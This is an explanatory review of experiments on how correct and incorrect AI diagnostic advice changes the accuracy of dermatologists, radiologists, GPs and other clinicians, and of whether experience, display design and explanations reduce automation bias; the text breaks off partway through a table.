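Yet when dermatologists were initially right and the network was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time. The next table shows how both results can be true.

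| First answers | Share of images | Dermatologist then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 0% |
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 27% | 46% |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 10% | 39% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 1% |

In 100 images, the dermatologists corrected 46% of their 27 errors (about 12) and gave up 39% of 10 correct answers (about 4). Their accuracy therefore rose by eight or nine percentage points.

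The dermatologists showed little sign of being able to tell when the network was right. They followed it in 46% of the disagreements in which it was right and 39% of those in which it was wrong, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (33 to 58 and 23 to 56). They gained because the network was right in nearly three out of four disagreements. Switching to its answer at random in half of the disagreements would have helped them about as much.

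The dermatologists would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted all of the network's diagnoses, because their accuracy would then have matched its 81.9%. But they followed it too often on the images it got wrong. The percentages in the table imply that their accuracy on those images fell by 22 points, from about 56% unaided to about 34%, while it rose by about 15 points on the images the network got right.

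Chance can't explain many of these switches, though it might explain many in Rosbach's study. The dermatologists in Maron's study could see their earlier answers and almost never changed them when the network agreed.

The dermatologists also made only partial use of the confidence shown on the screen. It averaged 33% when the network wrongly contradicted a dermatologist and 65% when it rightly contradicted one. The dermatologists switched more often when confidence was high, but the difference was modest, with an average of 63% where they switched and 54% where they did not.

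The dermatologists accepted the network's melanoma diagnoses more readily than its mole diagnoses. Of their switches, 72% were from mole to melanoma, partly because the network diagnosed melanoma more often than they did. A rough calculation from the published sensitivities and specificities, which allows for this difference, suggests that they switched in about half of the disagreements in which the network diagnosed melanoma and about three in ten of those in which it diagnosed a mole. They were therefore probably more likely to be misled by false alarms than by missed cancers, the reverse of what Taib's team found in mammography. Taib's software left some images unmarked, whereas this network gave a diagnosis for every lesion, and ignoring a diagnosis of melanoma is riskier than ignoring a diagnosis of mole.

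These results come from few readings. Each dermatologist correctly diagnosed only about ten images that the network got wrong, so the interval around 39% is wide. The team told the dermatologists beforehand that the network was about 80% accurate and gave them their results halfway through the readings with AI. The dermatologists followed the network in 38% of disagreements in the first half and 49% in the second. The increase was mostly in cases where they had been wrong, but the changes in sensitivity and specificity between the halves were not significant.

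### Two wrong answers for fifty general practitioners

General practitioners (GPs) see most skin lesions before a dermatologist does. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) asked 50 GPs in Britain to assess ten lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Three quarters of the GPs had less than five years' experience, and 70% had not used a dermatoscope in the past year. For each lesion, they read a short patient history and chose one of seven answers and a management plan. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and could revise both choices.

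The study is best known for finding that correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% when the advice was right, and that only 10% of GPs correctly disagreed when it was wrong. These figures come from different lesions, and the rise in correct diagnoses covers only half of the test.

| Lesions | Number | Correct unaided | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cases, right advice | 5 | 73.6% | 86.8% |
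| Uncertain cases, right advice | 3 | 37.5% | 54% |
| Wrong advice | 2 | 46% | 22% |

The AI gave wrong advice on two lesions, calling a harmless one malignant and a malignant one harmless. Fifty GPs diagnosed both, and 46 of their 100 diagnoses were correct before the advice and 22 after it. The advice therefore lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. The gap between the 22% and the 86.8% for everyday lesions is larger, about 65 points, because these two lesions were much harder to begin with.

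Readers can also calculate how many GPs changed their minds from the published test statistic. Micocci and colleagues used McNemar's test, which depends only on how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Their value, 22.04, exactly matches 24 changes from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The rate of switches to error is therefore 24 in 46, or 52%. By the same calculation, GPs gave up 30 of 54 right management plans and corrected one wrong plan.

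The 10% figure sounds worse than these results because it counts doctors instead of answers. The team calculated an index from each GP's answers before and after the wrong advice, and five of the 50 GPs scored above zero. This doesn't mean that the other 45 all got both lesions wrong. With two lesions per GP, the 22 correct final diagnoses must have come from at least 11 GPs.

The five GPs who resisted the wrong diagnoses used dermatoscopes more than the other 45 and were more confident in dermatology. These differences may explain their resistance, but five GPs and two lesions are too few to establish that. The GPs knew that the exercise was a simulation without a real AI, which could have made them less careful or less trusting.

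### Rashes on light and dark skin

The largest of these experiments used images of inflammatory skin diseases, which look like rashes rather than growths. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care physicians and about 270 other doctors from 39 countries. The 364 images covered 46 diseases, but most showed one of eight, including eczema, Lyme disease, secondary syphilis and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Dermatologists had checked the diagnoses by eye.

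The doctors typed up to three diagnoses, most likely first, without a list of answers to choose from. If these did not include the AI's suggestion, the doctors then saw it and could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. They learned the correct answer after every image.

The team randomly assigned each doctor to one of two AI versions. The first was a real neural network that diagnosed 47% of the images correctly. The team made the second by replacing about two thirds of the network's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The team warned doctors in the instructions that the AI was not perfectly accurate, but gave no figure.

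Without AI, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right in 27% of readings of the eight main diseases, and the primary care physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 13%. The weaker AI raised these figures to 36% and 22%, and the stronger one raised them further.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 1.2 points in each group, which was not statistically significant. Groh and colleagues report that both groups replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of readings. This figure understates how often doctors gave up a correct diagnosis, because it includes the many readings in which they had none to give up. If they were right as often on these images as on all the images together (27% for dermatologists and 14% for primary care physicians), they could have switched to the wrong suggestion in up to about 7% and 14%, respectively, of the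 readings they began with a correct diagnosis. Those rates are still low compared with Maron's and Micocci's experiments.

Doctors were more likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestion when all three of their own diagnoses were also wrong. In those readings, dermatologists made the suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary care physicians 14%. These changes don't lower accuracy, since one wrong diagnosis replaces another, but a patient could still be worse off if the new error leads to the wrong treatment or ends the search for the right one.

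Doctors also adopted suggestions more often when they came from a more accurate AI. On 236 images, the two versions made identical suggestions. Dermatologists added these to their diagnoses in 40% of readings with the weaker version and 47% with the stronger one, and primary care physicians did so in 54% and 61%. The doctors had presumably noticed from the feedback how often their version was right. Each remaining error of a more accurate system may therefore be more likely to mislead them, but the experiment doesn't settle this because the 236 images include both right and wrong suggestions.

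Before they saw the AI's suggestions, doctors were about four points less accurate on dark skin than on light. The weaker AI was about equally accurate on both, at 58% on dark skin and 56% on light for the eight main diseases. Its suggestions nevertheless widened the gap among primary care physicians by five points, though not among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Since wrong suggestions reduced accuracy so little overall, the gap most likely widened because these physicians gained less from correct suggestions when the skin was dark. A model's advice can therefore help some patients more than others even if the model, unlike Jabbour's, is unbiased.

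### Dermatologists who barely moved the slider

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating on a second slider and could adjust their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong about five lesions chosen at random.

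Accuracy rose by one point over all 24 lesions. It rose by three points when the AI's advice was right and fell by seven when it was wrong.

| | Readings | Correct unaided | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 4,237 | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Wrong advice | 1,115 | 51.0% | 43.9% |

Participants did about 27 points better on lesions with right AI advice than on those with wrong advice, but 16 of those points were there before anyone saw the AI. The five lesions randomly selected for wrong advice happened to be harder, which random selection does not prevent with so few cases. If Küper and colleagues had left out the unaided answers, as Dratsch's team did, someone reading the paper could have attributed all 27 points to the AI.

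Dermatologists who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice switched to a wrong answer 82 times out of 569 (14%). Those who first answered wrongly and then saw right advice corrected their answer 139 times out of 1,384 (10%). As in Maron's experiment, accuracy rose only because right advice was more common than wrong. The team reports that dermatologists moved very slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, but in both cases they moved on average only about a tenth of the way from their own rating to the AI's.

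The scoring makes some of these switches hard to interpret. A rating counted as correct if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, and anything in between was wrong for both. A dermatologist who lowered a melanoma's rating from 65 to 58 was therefore counted as switching to an error, though the AI had only made them less sure. One who lowered it from 95 to 65 changed the rating much more but was still counted as correct.

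### Wound photographs with half the advice wrong

Clinicians check chronic wounds for maceration, the softening of skin at the wound's edge by moisture, because it affects how they dress the wound. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) had 223 physicians and nurses decide whether maceration was present. The participants first worked without AI and then made 1,338 decisions with its recommendations.

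The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a right recommendation as with a wrong one. The abstract's phrase "ten times more likely" refers to these odds, not to probability. If clinicians were right 60% of the time with wrong advice, tenfold odds would make them right about 94% of the time with right advice, or roughly one and a half times as often. The abstract also reports that accuracy fell reciprocally with wrong advice, but this appears to be the same comparison in reverse, not a drop from unaided accuracy.

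Overall, the team found no clear change in accuracy from the phase without AI. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier report by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, apparently covers the same experiment with 210 of the participants. It states that each participant judged six images with AI and that half of the recommendations were wrong, which makes the overall result less surprising. The invitation told participants about the recommendations but not that they could be incorrect.

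Participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, a figure calculated from the averages for the two professions. Before the team adjusted for training and other factors, physicians agreed with 37.5% and nurses with 39.4%. Participants with a wound care certificate agreed with 29%, and those without one with 46%.

The 39% matches Maron's figure but measures something else, because it includes people, possibly many, who would have made the same mistake without the AI. *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, by Busch, Kücking and Hübner, reports a kappa of 0.39 for clinicians' agreement on maceration, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experiment's correct answers were themselves judgments by experts at two hospitals, because no laboratory test can confirm that a photograph shows maceration.

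### Why the losses differ

The next table compares the five experiments that have answers from before and after the advice. Several figures are calculated from published counts or percentages. The unaided figures for Groh's doctors cover all images, not just those with wrong suggestions.

| | Possible answers | Correct unaided | Loss with wrong advice | Correct first answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
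| Maron | Two | 56% | 22 points | 39% |
| Küper | Two, on a slider | 51% | 7 points | 14% |
| Micocci | Seven | 46% | 24 points | 52% |
| Tschandl | Seven | Not given | 6 points (median) | Not given |
| Groh, dermatologists | Free text | 27% | 1 point | Up to about 7% |
| Groh, primary care | Free text | 14% | 1 point | Up to about 14% |

Wrong advice rarely led readers to change a wrong answer to a right one, so the loss in accuracy roughly equals the unaided accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that readers gave up. Micocci's GPs were right 46% of the time unaided and gave up 52% of those correct answers, which gives a loss of about 24 percentage points.

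The number of possible diagnoses affects the first of these factors. With two options, someone who guesses is right half the time, so wrong suggestions can always lower accuracy considerably. Groh's primary care physicians had to choose from dozens of diseases and were right 14% of the time. Even if they had accepted every wrong suggestion, they would have lost about 14 points at most. The number of options also affects what an error means clinically. Some errors in Tschandl's seven-way task were confusions between two harmless growths, whereas every error in Maron's concerned a melanoma.

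But the number of options doesn't explain the largest differences in the table. Dermatologists in Maron and Küper had the same two options and similar unaided accuracy, yet those in Maron lost three times as much accuracy. Readers in Micocci and Tschandl all had seven options, and those in Micocci lost about four times as much. At least for Maron and Küper, the difference comes from how often readers gave up a right answer.

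The display is the most likely reason that Küper's dermatologists were misled less than Maron's. On Küper's slider, they could move toward the AI's rating without changing their diagnosis. A dermatologist who rated a melanoma at 80, saw that the AI rated it at 20 and moved a tenth of the way would end at 74, which still counts as correct. Maron's dermatologists could choose only melanoma or mole. If the slider is the reason, it should also have weakened the effect of correct advice, and the results fit this, since Küper's dermatologists corrected 10% of their errors and Maron's corrected 46%. Such a display doesn't help if it weakens correct advice as much as wrong advice. The two groups also differed in other ways, and Maron's 12 dermatologists were working on their own research project.

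The doctors in Groh's study could also add a suggestion to their list without replacing their leading diagnosis. When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, doctors used it nine percentage points less often. They also benefited less from correct suggestions, and the accuracy of their leading diagnosis was 12 points lower among dermatologists and seven points lower among primary care physicians.

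The errors also differed in how believable they were. Tschandl's team chose wrong diagnoses at random. Some of Groh's suggestions were random too, because the network could choose only from the eight main diseases and an "other" category, and whenever it chose "other" the software picked one of 36 less common diseases at random. A doctor looking at a rash could easily dismiss a suggestion such as acne scars or a tick bite. Micocci's team wrote its two errors to conflict with the GPs' own diagnoses in realistic cases. Its readers were also generalists, while most of Tschandl's were dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Either difference could account for much of the gap between Micocci's and Tschandl's experiments.

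Wrong advice can overturn fewer correct answers on hard images, because readers get fewer of them right unaided, but readers are also less sure of those answers. In Tschandl's first experiment, readers changed 37.5% of the diagnoses they had made slowly and 14.7% of those they had made quickly. Wrong advice should therefore reduce accuracy most on images that readers usually get right without being certain, and less on images that are obvious or that they usually get wrong. Readers can still be misled on easy images, however, since wrong labels made Bernstein's radiologists miss cancers that they had found unaided.

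## Whether experience protects readers

Researchers measure expertise in three ways. Some count a reader's years in practice. Others consider specialty, or whether the reader has trained for the task, as radiologists have for chest X-rays and emergency physicians mostly have not. A few measure skill directly, as accuracy without AI. These measures often give different results. Dratsch's least experienced readers were new to mammograms but apparently not to radiology, and a specialist with decades of practice can still read images poorly.

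Some researchers test whether experience affects how far wrong advice moves readers, and others test whether it affects how much readers gain from AI overall, when most of its advice is right. A trainee who gains a lot from right advice and loses a lot from wrong advice can have the same overall gain as a specialist who ignores both. Experience can therefore fail to predict the overall gain even if experienced readers resist wrong advice better.

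### False aneurysms shown to trainees and specialists

Kim and colleagues grouped their nine readers by neuroradiology experience: three residents with a year or less, three qualified radiologists with two to three years, and three qualified neuroradiologists with four to 14 years. On ten of the 20 MR angiograms (scans of the blood vessels), the software had wrongly marked normal anatomy as an aneurysm. Five of these false alarms were looping vessels and three were infundibula, small funnel-shaped widenings where a branch leaves an artery.

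Each group made 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots in each condition. The table shows how often each group rated a spot as certainly clear and how often it recommended a follow-up MRI.

| Readers | Certainly clear, unaided | Certainly clear, with AI | Follow-up MRI, unaided | Follow-up MRI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 residents | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| 3 radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
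| 3 neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

Only the residents' changes were statistically significant (p = 0.002 for the ratings and 0.005 for the follow-up recommendations). The three residents gave 12 fewer "certainly clear" ratings with AI. Each rated only ten spots, so at least two of them must have become less certain.

Without AI, the residents cleared these spots as often as the neuroradiologists did, but probably for different reasons. Unaided, the residents missed 31% of the real aneurysms and the neuroradiologists only 6%. A resident may therefore have called a spot clear because they had not noticed the bulge. When the software marked it, the resident had to decide what it was and often couldn't. A neuroradiologist who had already seen the bulge and recognized an infundibulum learned nothing from the mark.

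The residents also had good reason to trust the software, because it helped them find every aneurysm. The same three people gained the most from right advice and lost the most from wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for collapsed lungs, describes the same pattern across earlier experiments. It also warns that experience is not enough protection, because specialists in emergency medicine improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI. That is good evidence that specialists overlook things without AI, but it doesn't show how they respond when the AI is wrong.

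The neuroradiologists' resistance to wrong AI suggestions might be weaker in a hospital. Two readers told Kim's team that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, so a patient could still get an unneeded scan after the radiologist recognized a false alarm. The team attributes such comments to the more experienced readers.

### Students and radiographers with a poor model

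Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap between beginners and qualified staff in the online survey reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI model had done well in laboratory tests but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the survey. Each participant received three random examinations, judged each image first without a heatmap and then with one, and then saw the model's output for the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage.

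The table compares accuracy before any AI output with accuracy after all of it.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 49.2% to 62.6% (+13.4 points) | 62.3% to 57.5% (−4.8) |
| Students | 44.3% to 57.3% (+13.0) | 59.0% to 49.4% (−9.6) |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% to 65.2% (+14.7) | 68.6% to 64.3% (−4.3) |

Students lost about twice as much accuracy as radiographers when the AI was wrong, but the difference of 5.3 points amounts to only two or three answers in either group, because students gave 53 answers after a wrong verdict and radiographers gave 39. The published percentages give every examination the same weight, however many people judged it. If every answer counts equally, the losses are about six points for students and four for radiographers. Rainey and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' accuracy on the examinations that the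 AI got wrong (p = 0.33).

The baseline is also a problem for both groups, because the unaided answers concern single images and the final answers concern whole examinations. A fracture can be visible from only some angles, so people who have seen every view should do better even without a verdict from the AI. The measured gain from right verdicts may therefore be too high, and the measured loss from wrong ones too low. Participants also answered after reviewing all the images but before seeing the verdict. Those answers would have been a better baseline for the verdict's effect, but the team left them out of the analysis.

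The viewing conditions were also poor. Forty of the 94 participants took the survey on a phone, and only three used a diagnostic workstation. Even a qualified radiographer may miss a fracture on a small screen, so the survey may understate the value of experience.

Students said the AI's verdict had changed their diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for radiographers (p = 0.04).

### One experiment with 227 radiologists

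The largest body of evidence comes from a single experiment that three teams have analyzed. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, some with AI predictions and some without. For each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present. The AI predictions were also probabilities and came from a real model, CheXpert. The researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

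Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data from 140 of these radiologists to find out who benefits from AI, in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the benefit of AI as the reduction in this error.

The effect of AI varied widely among radiologists. In the half that did better with AI, the error shrank by an average of 0.47 points, and in the other half it grew by 0.36 points. Experience (up to six years or more), chest specialization and previous use of AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist benefited, and a model that combined all three did no better. The radiologists it predicted would benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09.

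Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict benefit from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on some patients and benefit on others, and found no significant association. When they used the same patients for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of extra benefit (p < 0.001). In that analysis, as with Povyakalo's six best readers, luck in the unaided readings affects both the measure of skill and the apparent effect of the software.

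Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, later included all 227 radiologists and scored their answers as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists seemed to gain slightly more, but the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The difference was clearer after Martin adjusted for calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate than equally well-calibrated colleagues gained about 0.7 points more (p = 0.005). Better calibrated radiologists also gained more than equally accurate colleagues with worse calibration. An earlier experiment, in which lay people judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, had found both patterns.

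Martin's result qualifies Yu's conclusion about measured skill more than it contradicts it. The association is not significant in a subsample of 140 that probably resembles Yu's, and Martin describes the additional checks as exploratory. Readers' knowledge of their own accuracy may still matter as much as the accuracy itself, because they have to decide when to give up their own answer.

### What the radiologists did when the model was wrong

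The size of the AI's error predicted its effect on the radiologists far better than their experience did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, the radiologists' error shrank by 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error grew by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 24.3). The AI's errors of this size were all overestimates, so they were in effect false alarms.

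A real model's mistakes therefore did affect qualified radiologists. But Yu and colleagues report this result for all the radiologists together, so it doesn't show whether the experienced ones were less affected. Their comparison by experience doesn't show this either, because it covers all the AI's predictions and large errors were very rare. Only 371 of the radiologists' assessments involved an error above 80 points, while 176,130 involved an error below 20.

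Agarwal and colleagues explain why these radiologists gained so little from a model that was more accurate than 78% of them. They describe how a person combines two sources of evidence with an equation in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

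A reader who combined their own judgement with the AI's prediction perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and would count only the information the AI adds. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1 but their *b* was below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow, judges it harmless and puts the probability of disease at 5%. Because of the same shadow, the AI gives 40%. Most patients don't have the disease, so the radiologist takes 40% as evidence for it and raises their estimate. This counts the shadow twice, because the radiologist had already considered it. In the experiment, AI made readings worse when radiologists had been confident that a finding was absent and when the AI's probability was in the middle of the scale.

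Wrong advice can therefore mislead even people who, on average, trust the AI too little. A sceptical radiologist who counts the same shadow twice as evidence still makes a mistake, though a smaller one than a trusting radiologist would make.

### The experience gradients side by side

The next table shows the least and most expert groups in seven experiments, with the number of readers in brackets.

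| Study | Meaning of expertise | Measure | Least expert | Most expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch | Time spent reading mammograms | Right-wrong gap | 60 points (11) | 37 points (5) |
| Kim | Specialty | Fall in "certainly clear" ratings at false alarms | 40 points (3) | 0 points (3) |
| Gaube | Specialty | Wrong diagnoses accepted | 62% (127) | 50% (138) |
| Groh | Specialty | Loss with wrong advice | 1 point (459) | 1 point (389) |
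| Rainey | Professional qualification | Loss with wrong advice | 10 points (54) | 4 points (40) |
| Yu | Years in practice | Gain from all advice | No significant difference (68) | No significant difference (68) |
| Povyakalo | Measured unaided accuracy | Change in sensitivity with prompts | +1.6 points on easier cancers (44) | −14.5 points on harder cancers (6) |

Differences by experience were largest in the experiments by Dratsch and Kim, where the least expert readers had done the task for a year or less. Everyone in Yu's analysis was a working radiologist, and the less experienced half had up to six years of practice. If readers develop resistance to the AI's errors mainly while first learning the task, comparing radiologists above and below six years of practice would miss most of the effect of experience.

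An experiment with trainees supports this explanation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers, while residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation were about as accurate with wrong estimates as with right ones. But the early-stage residents chose the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers even when the AI was right, so some of their errors came from not yet knowing the scale. The percentages are also all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 readings in each condition. Dratsch's middle group, with an average of 13 months of mammography, did only five points better with wrong suggestions than the beginners, so a year of practice is not always enough to protect readers.

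The most expert groups in the table are often tiny, and Pesapane's study had only two radiologists at each level. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found 13 studies that reported results for individual readers, many of which had only one person in an experience group. With one person in a group, the effect of seniority can't be separated from that person's habits. Even two groups of three could easily differ by chance, because radiologists with similar backgrounds responded very differently to AI in Yu's study.

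### Why experts might resist wrong advice

In most of these experiments, experts did not reject more of the AI's correct advice than less expert readers did, so lower trust alone probably does not explain why they resisted its errors. Gaube's radiologists accepted more correct diagnoses and fewer wrong ones than other physicians did. Rainey's radiographers rated their trust in the AI lower than students did during the survey (3.0 versus 3.5 out of 5), but correct verdicts helped them at least as much.

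The same pattern appears in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, in which physicians and medical students diagnosed middle-ear infections with an invented AI that was 86% accurate. The students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. Greater trust in the AI could explain the first mistake but not the second, because more trusting people would keep a wrong diagnosis less often.

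Distrust of AI probably plays a part in some specialties, and a reader who resists all advice loses the AI's benefits as well as avoiding its errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer when the AI agreed with it (p = 0.042), a mistake that Maron's dermatologists almost never made. Non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong answer with the AI's help. Tschandl's experts also changed fewer of their diagnoses than beginners did, and they gained nothing from the AI when they were confident.

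Experienced readers' higher starting accuracy explains some of their lead, because they can lose as much accuracy as less experienced readers and still finish ahead. On the examinations that Rainey's model got wrong, radiographers finished about 15 points ahead of students, but they had been almost ten points ahead before seeing any AI output, so about two thirds of the final difference had nothing to do with resisting the AI. Better unaided reading may also explain part of the experts' lead in Dratsch's and Gaube's experiments. In Gaube's, for example, a radiologist who ignored the advice and diagnosed well alone would still agree with correct advice and disagree with wrong advice.

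Kim's results are the best evidence that experts recognize the error itself, because residents and neuroradiologists started with the same share of clear ratings and only the residents' share changed. The result comes from only six people and ten false alarms, but it fits the kind of mistake the software made, since neuroradiologists see infundibula and looping vessels far more often than new residents do.

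This kind of knowledge should help most when the software marks something the reader can examine. It should help less with missed lesions, and Taib's experienced readers did find far fewer of the cancers their software had left unmarked. The residents with breast training did resist wrong estimates on cancers, but their AI gave an explicit risk estimate that they could compare with the image. Kim's team did not test missed aneurysms, although many of its readers worried little about misses and assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything.

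## Whether explanations, confidence scores and reading order help

A hospital can change what its software displays, and when, faster than it can turn a trainee into an experienced reader. If the software gives a reason for its advice, readers might notice when the reason is bad and reject the advice. A confidence score might show them which suggestions need a closer check. But a reason or a high score might instead make any suggestion more persuasive, including a wrong one.

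Readers who use explanations to judge the AI's advice should follow less of the wrong advice and still follow the right advice, while readers who are merely persuaded by explanations should follow more of both. If the AI is usually right, accuracy can rise either way, so researchers can test these predictions only by looking at right and wrong advice separately. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity for 76 dermatologists was 82.7% with explained AI diagnoses and 79.9% with unexplained ones, a difference that fits both predictions.

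Greater trust in an AI doesn't show that explanations help either, since trust is useful when the advice is right but harmful when it is wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, each of three kinds of explanation made ten radiologists more willing to adopt an AI for lung cancer.

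### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and their colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. A local explanation points to the part of the image behind the AI's advice, here with a box. A global explanation describes how the AI works in general. In this study, the AI supposedly compared each X-ray with a typical example of the disease, which the physician saw beside the patient's X-ray. The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024).

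The team reused the eight patients and the invented advice from Gaube's first survey. Each physician again got wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases and correct advice on the other six. Physicians opened the X-ray first and called up the advice when they were ready, without first recording a diagnosis. The team randomly assigned each physician one kind of explanation.

| | Box on the X-ray | Comparison image |
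|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, boxes clearly helped more than comparison images. The largest difference was on a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed when shown a box and 46% when shown a comparison image. A broken rib is easy to overlook, and a picture of someone else's fracture doesn't show where to look.

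When the advice was wrong, the difference of 2.5 points was not significant, but with only 429 such readings, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If those readings are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better.

Physicians shown boxes also agreed with the advice faster, even when it was wrong. Prinster's team calls this "simple trust" and warns that boxes could increase reliance on wrong advice. That is possible, but a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray, so faster agreement doesn't necessarily mean less careful checking.

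Accuracy with wrong advice was much lower in Prinster's study than in Gaube's survey, probably because Prinster's team required the right diagnosis, while Gaube's team counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct. Many doctors who reject wrong advice evidently make a different mistake instead.

Every physician in Prinster's experiment saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. Bernstein and colleagues did compare reading with and without boxes, but the radiologists always saw the boxes in the last session.

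### Heatmaps and attitudes in mammography

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues included a group without explanations. They recruited 92 radiologists, mostly from Iran and the rest from Europe, who gave a BI-RADS category to each breast on 15 mammograms. The AI was fictional, and its suggestions were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts, six by one category and two by two categories. Radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

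In the first experiment, one group could open only the AI's suggestion. A second group could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a bar chart showing how strongly features such as a mass's shape and the woman's age had supposedly influenced the AI. The groups' errors did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, all the radiologists had both explanations, and the team tried to change their attitudes beforehand. Some watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, some about its weaknesses and some about both, and a control group watched no video. Again, the groups did not differ significantly. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* similarly reports that the type of introductory tutorial had no significant effect on how radiologists assessed lung nodules. Warnings did reduce errors among Vicente and Matute's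 lay volunteers, who learned how often the AI they were about to use was wrong, whereas the videos covered medical AI in general.

These null results are weaker evidence than 2,760 ratings would suggest, because the 92 radiologists were split among seven groups of about 13 each. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the experiment hardly tested the bar chart.

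The measure of error may also have hidden an effect of the explanations. When Rezazade Mehrizi's team compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, the average errors were 0.06 and 0.05 categories. But 36% of all ratings were wrong, each by at least one category, so the averages could be this small only if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half too low, so if the team compared the explanation groups in the same way, even a heatmap that led radiologists to reject every wrong suggestion would hardly have changed the average.

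### Four displays for people judging moles

A much larger experiment found that explanations can make wrong advice more harmful. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 lay people 12 photographs each and asked whether each image showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was wrong about two of each person's 12 images. The 2025 paper is a preprint of one that Nature Medicine published on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

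The team randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the answers people gave before they saw the AI.

| Display | What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | The AI's diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
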